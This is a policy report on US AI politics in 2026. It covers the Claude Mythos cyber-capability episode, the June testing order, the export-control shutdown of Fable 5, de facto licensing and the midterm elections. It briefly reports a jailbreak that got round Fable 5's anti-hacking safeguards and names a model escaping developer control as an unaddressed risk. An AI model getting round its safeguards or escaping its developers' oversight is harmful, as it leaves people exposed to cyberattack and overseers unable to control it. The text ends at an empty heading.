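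The researchers are not neutral about what their findings imply. Their organisations include the Seismic Foundation, which works to raise public concern about AI, and the paper argues that campaigners should mobilise people over jobs and children to win rules that also reduce catastrophic risks. Anton Leicht generally takes nearly the opposite view, that making AI more salient could backfire. The researchers' own focus groups gave one reason for caution, because people cared a great deal about their jobs but tended to see retraining as their own responsibility rather than a political matter.

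### Distraction or a first set of rules

These disputes may distract governments from larger questions. Between May 2025 and November 2026, Congress spent much of its limited attention to AI debating which level of government should make the rules, and it passed no rules for the most capable models. The "woke AI" order dealt with political bias, and the Pentagon quarrel did not settle how autonomous weapons should be used. A ban on companion chatbots for teenagers would do nothing about a model that can break into computer networks. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge this danger. They warn that campaigns over everyday harms may end in age limits and parental controls that calm the public without giving regulators any new abilities.

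The other reading is that the harms are real and the rules are among the first that AI companies have to obey. State laws support this reading. California's laws on companion chatbots and frontier models both took effect on January 1, 2026 (National Law Review, *U.S. AI Law*, 2026), and New York has also passed laws on both subjects. Child safety does not appear to have crowded out larger risks in these two states, which have done more about frontier models than almost any others. Congress had already failed to regulate powerful models in 2023 and 2024, when it spent much less time on chatbots and children.

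The fight over preemption matters to both readings. Many of those who defeated the ten-year ban were concerned about children, musicians or states' rights, but their votes also protected California's frontier law, which the ban would have put at risk. AI safety advocates probably could not have won 99 Senate votes by themselves.

The argument that these disputes are a distraction is strongest for the "woke AI" order and the Pentagon quarrel, which drew attention to AI mainly as a test of political loyalty. It is weaker for child safety, although most of the state laws are too new to have shown whether they work. Of the measures in those laws, California's audits may be the most useful beyond child safety, because the FRONTIER Act would also depend on independent auditors. But it is much easier to check whether a chatbot encourages a teenager to keep secrets than whether a frontier model could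 help someone build a weapon.

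## The White House after Claude Mythos, April to December 2026

In early April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not sell to the public because it was too good at breaking into computers. The Trump administration had spent much of the previous 15 months removing rules on AI and warning Europe against writing new ones. Its response to Mythos is the clearest test so far of whether a jump in AI capability can prompt an executive branch to act.

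| Date (2026) | Who did what | Legal power | Main trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 7 | The heads of the Treasury and the Federal Reserve warn large banks | None needed | Warning from Anthropic |
| May 21 | Trump calls off the signing of an order on testing AI models | None needed | Lobbying and rivalry with China |
| June 2 | Trump signs a milder version | General presidential authority | Officials' fear of cyberattacks, with support from large AI companies |
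| June 12 | The Commerce Department bars foreigners from two Anthropic models | Export control law | Warnings from Amazon and other companies, and suspicion of China |
| June 26 | OpenAI limits the release of GPT-5.6 | None: the government asked | Officials' concern about powerful models |
| June 30 | The Commerce Department lifts its controls | Export control law | Promises from Anthropic |
| September | Trump rejects calls for slower AI development | None needed | Rivalry with China |
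| September and November | Trump and President Xi Jinping discuss AI | The president's control of foreign policy | Rivalry with China and shared risks |

### A warning to the banks

Anthropic had found that Mythos could exploit weaknesses in "every major operating system and every major web browser", according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). The model could link several weaknesses into a complete attack without human help. Anthropic first gave it to 12 technology and financial companies, then to about 40 more, so that they could repair their software before criminals had similar tools. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, later judged that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting weaknesses but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

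Anthropic briefed senior officials before the announcement. On April 7, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of several of the largest US banks to warn them about possible cyberattacks. They could arrange the meeting quickly because most of the bankers were already in Washington for other meetings. The meeting was private, and *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, in the Yale Journal on Regulation, uses it to argue that such meetings should follow a formal procedure.

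Bloomberg first reported the meeting two days after it took place, so press coverage did not cause it. Mythos does not fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event because officials learned of the danger before the public did.

The United States had been at war with Iran since the end of February, and in mid-June it was still putting pressure on Iran's economy and on Iran's hold on the Strait of Hormuz. Bessent could still act during the war because a cabinet secretary can call a meeting without the president. Trump seems to have given Mythos little attention at this stage. On April 17 the White House held what it called a productive introductory meeting with Anthropic. When reporters asked Trump about it, he said "I have no idea", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Meeting Was Productive, White House Says* (2026). By then his staff were moving to give federal agencies access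 to Mythos, seven weeks after he had told every agency to stop using Anthropic's products.

### The order Trump cancelled and then signed

Officials from several departments spent weeks negotiating an executive order on testing new models for hacking ability. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated their support. Trump was due to sign the order on May 21, in front of cameras and alongside technology executives. He called off the signing hours beforehand, after talking to Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and David Sacks. Sacks had stepped down as the White House's AI "czar" in March but still advised the president.

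Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he "didn't want to do anything to get in the way of that lead". A source quoted in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) gave a simpler reason, that Trump "just hates regulation". Companies also objected that the draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before its release. Some in the industry wanted 14 days.

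None of these accounts gives the war as a reason for the delay. The war may still have taken up time that Trump or his staff would have spent on the order, but lobbying and Trump's dislike of regulation are enough to explain the delay.

Twelve days later, Trump signed nearly the same text. According to PPC Land, he signed it on June 2 without a public ceremony. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* credits his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, with reviving the order alongside Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Executives at several of the largest AI companies helped by telling the administration that it could not put off a decision forever, because their models would only become more powerful. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) found two notable changes from the May draft: the review period fell to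 30 days, and the commerce secretary gained a consulting role.

WIRED describes the order as a victory for Wiles. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* takes it as evidence that "accelerationists", who want AI to advance as fast as possible, were still in charge. Both readings are partly right, because the testing scheme survived the lobbying but is voluntary.

### What the June order set up

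The order, as published in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to build a scheme with three parts:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA) measures a model's hacking ability with a classified test. Its director decides whether the model is powerful enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.
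3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of power grids, banks and similar systems can prepare.

The order ties the 30 days to when a company first shares a model with outside partners, which happens before public release, so the public may wait longer than a month. Several news reports instead tied the 30 days to the public release.

The order also told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies would coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. CSIS thought the Treasury's role reflected how active Bessent had been on the subject, but worried that most of the government's cyber expertise lay in agencies that had only a consulting role. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* warned that collecting sensitive details about models and threats in federal systems could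 attract hackers. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations expected the hardest task to be deciding which models the scheme covers.

PPC Land notes that the scheme closely resembles the Biden-era review that Trump abolished in January 2025. The main difference is that reporting was compulsory under Biden, whereas Trump's order relied on the president's general authority and asked for cooperation. One clause of the order ruled out using the scheme to create any mandatory licence for new models.

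### Three days on the market

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its newer Mythos 5 model with safeguards meant to prevent its use for hacking. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak, a way around those safeguards, and told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the officials encouraged Jassy to tell Bessent, and that he did so that day, adding that other companies' models were a concern too.

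At least five other companies also contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to The Decoder, and Cairncross called a meeting. Accounts of the next few hours, on June 12, differ. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official says that hours of attempts to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable failed. A source at Anthropic says the company received a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take down both models, with no details of the threat.

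Shortly after 5 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, it needed a licence to let any foreign national, including its own employees, use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the jailbreak amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws without any trick. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, called the government's response wildly disproportionate. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders signed an open letter making a similar argument.

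They may well have been right about this jailbreak. But Anthropic had spent two months telling officials that models of this class were too dangerous for general release without safeguards. Once Amazon reported that the safeguards had failed, officials could not easily accept Anthropic's word that the failure was minor.

### Whether using a chatbot counts as exporting it

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department often sends such letters to chip companies about customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented because it applied to every foreigner in the world.

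Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two legal provisions cited in the letter. The first concerns military intelligence users from listed countries, including Russia and China, but the letter covered all foreigners and identified no military use. The second, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

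Even if that second provision covers AI models, it is doubtful that letting someone use one is an export. Under the rules, "releasing" technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. If Anthropic gave a French student in Boston Fable's weights, the numbers that make the model work, this would probably be an export to France. But a student who asks Fable to correct an essay sees only the corrected essay, and the department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

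The government's best reply is that access to a model may eventually give away part of the technology, because someone who asks it enough questions can use the answers to train a rival model, a process called distillation. The Harvard essay compares this to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can work backwards from a finished program to something like its original code, but the rules still do not count giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The chance of a slow and difficult reconstruction is not normally enough to make access an export.

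In May 2025, the Commerce Department rescinded a Biden-era rule that would have created an export category for model weights. That rule might have suited the administration better than the Anthropic directive. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in court on June 23, 2026, a week before the government lifted it.

### Safety, China or a grudge

Besides responding to the jailbreak, officials imposed the controls because they suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026). Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak.

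Herrera and Nolan, drawing on the Washington Post, write that trust had already broken down. The administration had approved 111 organisations, many of them abroad, to use Mythos. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of links to China. The NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

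Many observers suspected revenge for the company's quarrel with the Pentagon. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* voiced that suspicion and called the result the worst kind of licensing, arbitrary and imposed after the fact. Sacks denied any connection and said the administration valued Anthropic's technical skill. Reporting in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) suggests that personal dislike played some part.

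Revenge alone is an unlikely explanation, since the NSA's earlier pressure reflected a concern about foreign access that predated the jailbreak. The government's treatment of OpenAI two weeks later also counts against it. Bad relations probably had more influence on how harsh the measure was and how little time Anthropic had to respond.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30 and Anthropic restored Fable the next day. The company had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models, report malicious activity, and limit Mythos 5 to approved American organisations, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. It was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded the officials, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Other developers could therefore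 learn little from the case about how to avoid similar controls.

### From a voluntary scheme to something like a licence

OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6, but on June 26 it previewed the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that the change came "at the request of the US government" and called it bad news. Officials had cited no law, and did not need to after what had happened to Anthropic. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

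Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took this as settling whether Anthropic was a special case. People with very different politics reached the same conclusion. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued on the day of OpenAI's announcement that the June order had really created an involuntary licensing system. The progressive Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argued that the government sets the standard, chooses who gets early access and decides when the public can have the model, and that these steps together amount to a licence even though no single one does.

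The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an analysis for the legal site Lawfare, listed what was still unknown, including which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two sources are not independent. Officials were still declining to release details in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

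Secrecy makes favouritism possible, even if nobody has yet shown that it happened. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but leaves out the Democratic National Committee. It concedes that another administration might have restricted Mythos for legitimate reasons, but objects that outsiders cannot tell a legitimate restriction from an abusive one.

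There is strong evidence that two companies were subject to a licensing system in the summer of 2026. It is harder to tell whether the system also applied to later models, because developers do not have to announce that they are waiting for approval.

### The case for a voluntary approach

The White House saw no contradiction in its policy. The June order opens by crediting America's lead in AI partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Liz Huston, a White House spokesperson, called the order a "commonsense approach of collaborating with industry to balance innovation and security". In a social media post quoted by the law firm King & Spalding, the White House denied that it was overseeing AI models at all, saying this "would have chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

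A voluntary scheme also has practical advantages. Agencies could build one in two months, whereas Congress had failed to pass a general AI law in more than three years. Officials can update a test as models improve without asking Congress to amend a law. Keeping the test classified hides from attackers which abilities the government fears most. The leading developers already submitted models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation for testing, so they needed little persuading.

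These arguments depend on a company being able to refuse. Anthropic disagreed with the officials on June 12 and lost two products within hours. IAPP reported that a senior official had described the export controls to Politico as "a last resort" after hours of pleading with the company had failed. The official meant to show restraint, but the remark also shows that refusing did little to protect the company.

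In its statement, Anthropic supported letting the government block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts. The Atlantic Council also wanted legislation, because a later president can easily undo executive measures. The administration had moved from a first warning to decisions and working procedures in about four months, but it had done little to make them last.

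The scheme also covers only models with "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or that escaped its developers' control, would not qualify for those reasons alone. Cyber risk was easier to fit into existing work because the NSA, the Treasury and the cybersecurity agency already defended networks and banks, and because officials can watch a jailbreak on a screen.

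### Companies ask for a slower pace

From July, people in the AI industry asked Washington to deal with a broader danger. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter of July 28. It urged the US government to support international work on ways to "deliberately pace" the automation of AI research, in which AI systems increasingly build their own successors. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk supported the call, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Four months earlier, Musk was among those who spoke to Trump before Trump dropped the testing order.

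Trump rejected the idea. On September 14, he wrote that the only safeguard AI needed was a strong president with a high IQ, and that the country had one, as the Czech news site Lidovky.cz reported in *Jsem dostatečná pojistka proti nevyzpytatelné umělé inteligenci, prohlásil Trump*. He mocked Amodei for posing as an angel and used the June controls as an argument against further rules, saying his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing harm.

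According to 24 Chasa's Bulgarian report *Тръмп се обяви за човек с високо IQ*, Vice President JD Vance found it odd that so many AI companies were begging the government to regulate them and compared the request to a Trojan horse. Sacks warned of regulatory capture, in which large companies welcome rules that they can afford to follow and smaller rivals cannot. That worry is reasonable for rules that cover every developer, but it applies less well to Amodei's later proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which were aimed at frontier labs. The proposals included outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. Amodei still opposed a general pause. On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed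 human ability.

The administration listened when Anthropic warned it in April, but Amodei failed to persuade it in September. In April, Anthropic described a specific danger to banks and software, and the government could respond by calling a meeting or testing a model. In September, the companies described what might happen if AI kept improving so quickly, and the remedy would have slowed an industry that Trump called a golden goose. He was also defending data centres against growing public anger before the November elections. Kauno diena's Lithuanian report *Trumpas* describes him promising to cherish the industry and watch it grow, and dismissing predictions of catastrophe as a hoax.

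### Talks with Xi

Bessent had wanted to explore a framework for advanced AI with China, but the administration put that on hold until it had settled its domestic AI policy. A person familiar with the matter told WIRED that the June order allowed the effort to proceed.

After a summit between Trump and Xi in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account was that AI should stay "always under human control". Bessent said the two leaders wanted humans involved in every military decision made with AI. Voice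 of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement from the talks included this.

Biden and Xi had already discussed AI in California in November 2023 and agreed to set up talks between their governments. It is unclear how much Trump and Xi added to this. A channel for incidents could be valuable in a crisis if both governments staff and answer it, but an unwritten understanding about weapons gives neither side anything to check.

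Rivalry with China had pushed the White House both towards and away from controlling AI all year. Trump cited it when he dropped the order in May and again when he refused to slow the industry in September. In June, suspicion of China contributed to the strictest action his government had taken against an AI company. An official who sees AI mainly as a contest with China can therefore favour very tight control over who uses a model and still oppose any limit on how fast companies build the next one.

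### The position in December

On October 4, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI and keep America ahead. "Super intelligence" was now his preferred name for AI, and later that month he promised to ban the term "artificial intelligence" from official documents. RadarOnline's *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (2026) lists the force's leaders as Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office, and the Pentagon's technology chief. The list does not include Bessent or Cairncross, who had done most to bring about the June order.

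On November 6, three days after his party lost the midterm elections, Trump wrote, "As President, I am 100% in favor of Super Intelligence (SI)". The rest of the post mainly offered to work with states that wanted to become rich from AI, and called leaders who refused foolish. Hindustan Times' *Trump vows to back US states looking to build AI-driven wealth* contrasted the post with Democrats' plans to require independent safety assessments once they controlled Congress in January. The Justice Department had meanwhile set up a task force on crimes involving advanced AI, which fits the administration's habit of pursuing people who misuse AI while leaving its development alone.

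In early December the June order was still in force and its framework was still secret. Trump continued to support faster development, and his officials could still interrupt a release. A developer preparing a new model had to take both into account. Its main public guide to what the government might do was the treatment of Anthropic and OpenAI in June.

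## The US midterm elections of November 2026

On November 3, 2026, Democrats won both chambers of Congress from President Trump's party. An early count in Akin's *A Political Shakeup* (2026) gave them 237 House seats, 19 more than they needed for a majority, with 51 races still undecided. Their Senate majority was at least 54 of the 100 seats, according to The American Conservative's *Dems Score Stunning Midterm Wins*.

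In June, *Data centres to deepfakes*, by Birnbaum and Allison, quoted a researcher who called the midterms "the first AI election". Hashim (2026) disagreed in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, published the day after the vote. He thought AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but he expected the result to greatly affect what Congress did about AI.

### How high AI ranked

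Few voters brought up AI when pollsters let them choose the subject. In July, Pew asked registered voters which one issue they would most like their local candidates for Congress to talk about. Pew Research Center's *Economic issues are top of mind for voters in the midterms* lists every answer that at least 4% gave, and AI is not among them. The economy came first with 29%, followed by government ethics and reform with 9%. In October, the New York Times and Siena asked people to name the most important issue for their vote. Fewer than 0.5% named AI or data centres, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Was this the AI election?*

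Few senior congressional aides expected AI to be a top issue for voters. When Punchbowl News asked them in April to pick the three issues that would matter most to voters, 93% chose inflation and the cost of living, and 6% chose AI and data centres. There was almost no difference between the parties.

Far more voters called AI important when pollsters asked about it by name. AP's *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* reports that about four in ten registered voters wanted new AI laws to be a high priority for the next Congress. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 44% called AI very important to their vote, which put it 11th of 16 issues. In an exit poll of nearly 80,000 people, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* found that data centres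 were a major factor for over half of voters, but not the most important one.

| Poll (2026) | What people could answer | AI | Economy or prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, July | One issue, in their own words | Under 4% | 29% |
| Punchbowl News, April | Three issues (staff guessing what voters would say) | 6% | 93% |
| AP, October | Any number of high priorities for Congress | About 40% | About 80% |
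| Pew Research Center, October | Any number of "very important" issues | 44% | 84% |
| Exit poll, November | Any number of crucial or major factors | 56% | 89% |

### Why the figures are compatible

Most of the spread comes from the usual gap between open questions and prompted ratings. Respondents to the exit poll could call more than one issue a major factor, and 90% did so for corruption, 89% for the cost of living and 56% for AI. These shares add up to 235%, so the average voter counted more than two of the three. Only 11% did not count the cost of living, so at most 11% can have counted AI without it. At least 45% therefore counted both, which is most of the voters who counted AI.

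Polls may also record some concern about AI under other categories. A voter who blames a data centre for a high electricity bill could easily answer "the cost of living". *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) found that 54% of adults were very concerned about the price of electricity and 49% about AI's role in the economy. No poll shows how many people had both electricity prices and AI in mind when they answered.

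In slides from early 2026, Blue Rose Research (2026), a polling firm that works with Democrats, ranked AI 29th of 39 issues but found that it had gained more importance over the previous year than any other. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* cited the firm's polling to report that AI was a bigger election issue than guns, climate change or abortion. Pew's October figures were closer to a tie, with abortion at 46%, guns at 45%, AI at 44% and the environment at 41%. AI had caught up with issues that American parties have fought over for decades, partly because Democratic voters cared less about abortion and guns than in 2022.

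Neither party had won the public's trust on AI. In Pew's July survey, 51% of adults said they agreed with neither party's AI policies. Navigator Research had found the previous winter that 23% trusted Democrats more to handle AI and 25% trusted Republicans more. But Democrats had more reason to raise it, because 54% of their voters called AI very important, compared with 34% of Republican voters.

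### What candidates did with the issue

Democrats in more than 130 races for Congress or governor ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres, according to an analysis by the news site Semafor, quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). In Texas, Gina Hinojosa promised an immediate halt to new data centres and unseated Governor Greg Abbott. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown called Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers" and beat him. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) names five winning House candidates who relied on similar themes, including Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who made his support for state AI laws central to his campaign.

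Most of this campaigning concerned data centres, electricity bills and billionaires. Candidates said much less about what the most capable models could do. Mallory McMorrow, who sought the Democratic nomination for the Senate in Michigan, was an exception, with an unusually detailed AI agenda that included existential risks. She lost the nomination to Abdul El-Sayed, who supported a moratorium on data centres until federal protections were in place and won the seat in November. One primary cannot show which message on AI was stronger, since the two candidates differed on many other things.

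Senator Mark Warner, who made AI a main plank of his re-election campaign, explained the appeal by telling Birnbaum and Allison that it was hard to find "a better bogeyman". A former member of Biden's technology staff gave a more sympathetic explanation in The Contrarian's *Memo to Democrats*, writing that the White House had made AI policy in 2023 without a real mandate because most Americans did not yet know enough about AI to demand anything, and that data centres later gave voters something to demand.

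Republicans were in a harder position. Trump said before the election that people who wanted to live in squalor should do without a data centre. As the vote approached, many of his party's candidates distanced themselves from him on data centres, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*. A Republican lobbyist told Miller and colleagues that the slogan about beating China "did not resonate at all" where the party most needed it to.

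### Whether AI decided votes

The best evidence that it did comes from the August survey of 1,000 adults reported in the Talking Points Memo article. In that survey, 65% opposed data centres in their communities. Among those opponents, 48% planned to vote for the Democrat in their House race and 25% for the Republican.

Much of that gap would appear even if data centres changed nobody's vote. In the survey, 76% of Democrats opposed data centres, compared with 52% of Republicans. Pew's July survey found 43% backing the Democrats and 37% backing the Republicans. If the same shares of voters are Democrats and Republicans, and all of them vote for their own party, then every 100 voters include about 33 Democratic opponents of data centres and 19 Republican ones. That is a ratio of 1.7 to 1, compared with 1.9 to 1 in the August survey.

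To address this problem, the researchers adjusted for party, ideology and demographic characteristics. Opposition to data centres was still associated with planning to vote for Democrats. That opposition may have led some people to choose Democrats. People who had already chosen a Democrat may also have come to oppose data centres after hearing their candidate criticise them for months.

Republican voters are a useful test of whether data centres changed votes, because many of them disagreed with their party's president on the issue. The CBS exit poll found that most opposed having a data centre built in their area, but that they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. In Pew's October poll, 44% of Republican voters said they disliked leaders who supported local data centres, 14% liked them, and 42% did not mind either way. Even voters who disliked such leaders could still prefer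 them to their opponents.

Prices and the war with Iran influenced people's votes much more than AI did, and each problem made the other worse. Petrol cost $1.27 a gallon more in mid-October than a year earlier, according to Outlook India's *Trump Agenda Trails Cost Of Living And Iran War In Voters’ Priorities*. The share of Americans who were very concerned about petrol prices rose from 34% in January, before the war, to 56% in July. In an October poll about priorities for the next Congress, 80% of registered voters chose lowering the cost of living and 68% chose ending the war.

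In a survey of about 80,000 voters, about four in ten said they had voted for Congress to express opposition to Trump, according to Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms*. Voters in nearly every demographic group moved towards the Democrats compared with 2024, which suggests a national cause more than local disputes about construction.

The size of the victory makes it even less likely that AI decided who controls Congress. By Akin's early count, the Democrats would have needed to lose 20 of their House seats to fall short of a majority. Miller and colleagues name only five House winners who made AI or data centres central, and all five campaigned while petrol was above $4 a gallon. It is a little more plausible that AI decided control of the Senate, where the loss of four seats would have left a 50–50 split and let Vice President JD Vance break ties. Brown,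 El-Sayed and James Talarico of Texas had all taken a stand on data centres.

AI may well have tipped some close races. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026), which summarises an article by the technology journalist Casey Newton, reasonably ranks prices, the war and corruption as the main reasons voters punished Republicans, followed by anger at the administration's closeness to technology companies.

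### What the campaign groups bought

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI policy. Super PACs are political groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. One network, Leading the Future, raised more than $125 million in 2025, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. It wants a single set of national rules in place of state laws.

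Its rival, Public First, supports stricter regulation. Anthropic gave the non-profit group behind Public First $40 million during 2026, at least part of which the group may not spend on elections (The New Republic, *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*). Both companies say the networks are independent of them (Los Angeles Times, *'I got crushed'*, 2026).

In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated from official filings that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, in which parties choose their candidates. They spent $21.3 million of that, or 42%, for or against Alex Bores, a New York state legislator running for Congress who had written the state's law on frontier models. Bores lost the primary in June but told Sledge that the spending had raised the profile of AI as an issue.

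| Contest | Who spent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York, Democratic House primary | Both networks, $21.3 million for or against Bores | Bores lost |
| North Carolina, Democratic House primary | Public First, $1.6 million for Valerie Foushee | Foushee won narrowly |
| Texas, Republican House primary | Leading the Future, about $750,000 for Chris Gober | Gober won outright |
| Montana, Republican House primary | A group funded by Brockman, $877,000 against Al Olszewski's campaign | Olszewski lost by 30 points |
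| South Carolina, Senate election | An ally of Leading the Future, $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |

Counting wins is a poor way to compare the two networks, because a group that backs favourites can win often without changing any results. Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* observed in March that Leading the Future was backing candidates who were going to win anyway, while Public First was funding close races. Gober, one of Leading the Future's candidates, had Trump's endorsement and never faced a close contest.

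The results are also weak evidence of what voters think of AI, because the networks seldom mentioned it. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns. One advertisement praised a Utah Democrat because he "fought back against MAGA", Trump's movement, and another called Gober a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future supported both men, through its Democratic and Republican branches respectively. The Nation's *Crypto, AI, and AIPAC Super PACs Are Spending in Lockstep Against Progressives* also found that the industry's campaigns seldom mentioned AI.

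Both sides also sometimes hid their spending. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules. Transformer's *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity* reports that Public First backed a Colorado Democrat through a PAC focused on Latino voters.

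Only 5% of the industry networks' direct spending went to contested general-election races. Leading the Future could have spent more. By October 26 it had spent $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million. Observers told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. Another possible reason is that most House districts are safe for one party, so a candidate the groups had helped to win that party's primary would usually win in November without further spending.

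The exception was South Carolina, where Building the Future, a new group closely linked to the network, spent $4.8 million in the final weeks trying to save Senator Graham. Trump had won the state by 18 points. Graham's defeat shows that the money could not overcome a strong national swing, but not that it hurt Graham. The same caution applies to the much larger sums that technology billionaires gave to Republicans generally, such as the $224 million that Elon Musk spent in Texas.

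The spending could still affect Congress. Hashim expects members to fear the industry's groups less after November. But by September, Leading the Future's Democratic branch had intervened in 15 Democratic primaries. It also endorsed Representative Josh Gottheimer, a leader of a House commission on AI. The new majority therefore includes members who are indebted to the industry or may want its help in 2028.

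### Plans for January

Democrats began using the result before they had any new powers. Representative Greg Casar, who leads the party's progressives in the House, called it an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake". Senator Ed Markey joked that the party would need new forests to make the paper for its subpoenas.

National Law Review reports that senior Democrats on House committees asked five frontier AI companies to tell Congress within 48 hours of detecting a safety incident or a case of misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The companies could refuse in November, when Democrats were still in the minority. From January, the same Democrats will run the committees and can subpoena documents and testimony.

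The main proposals for laws go in different directions:

- **Safety standards.** Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to lead the Senate Commerce Committee, wants enforceable federal standards, independent audits before release and compulsory reporting of incidents.
- **Liability.** Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would let people sue a developer when its AI causes harm by doing something that would be illegal for a person. It would leave state laws in place.
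- **Taxes.** Democrats on the tax committees want to raise more from AI companies and data centres, partly by withdrawing a rule that lets businesses deduct the cost of equipment sooner.

Hashim predicted that Congress would pass a law stronger than the FRONTIER Act in the first months of 2027. He expected it to require testing and government approval of the most powerful models. Trahan and Obernolte's unresolved dispute over state laws could slow such a bill.

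After the election, analysts still expected heavy AI investment in 2027, Revell (2026) reported in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*. But Goldman Sachs warned that temporary bans might affect about 45% of planned growth in US data-centre capacity.

### Votes, vetoes and rival priorities

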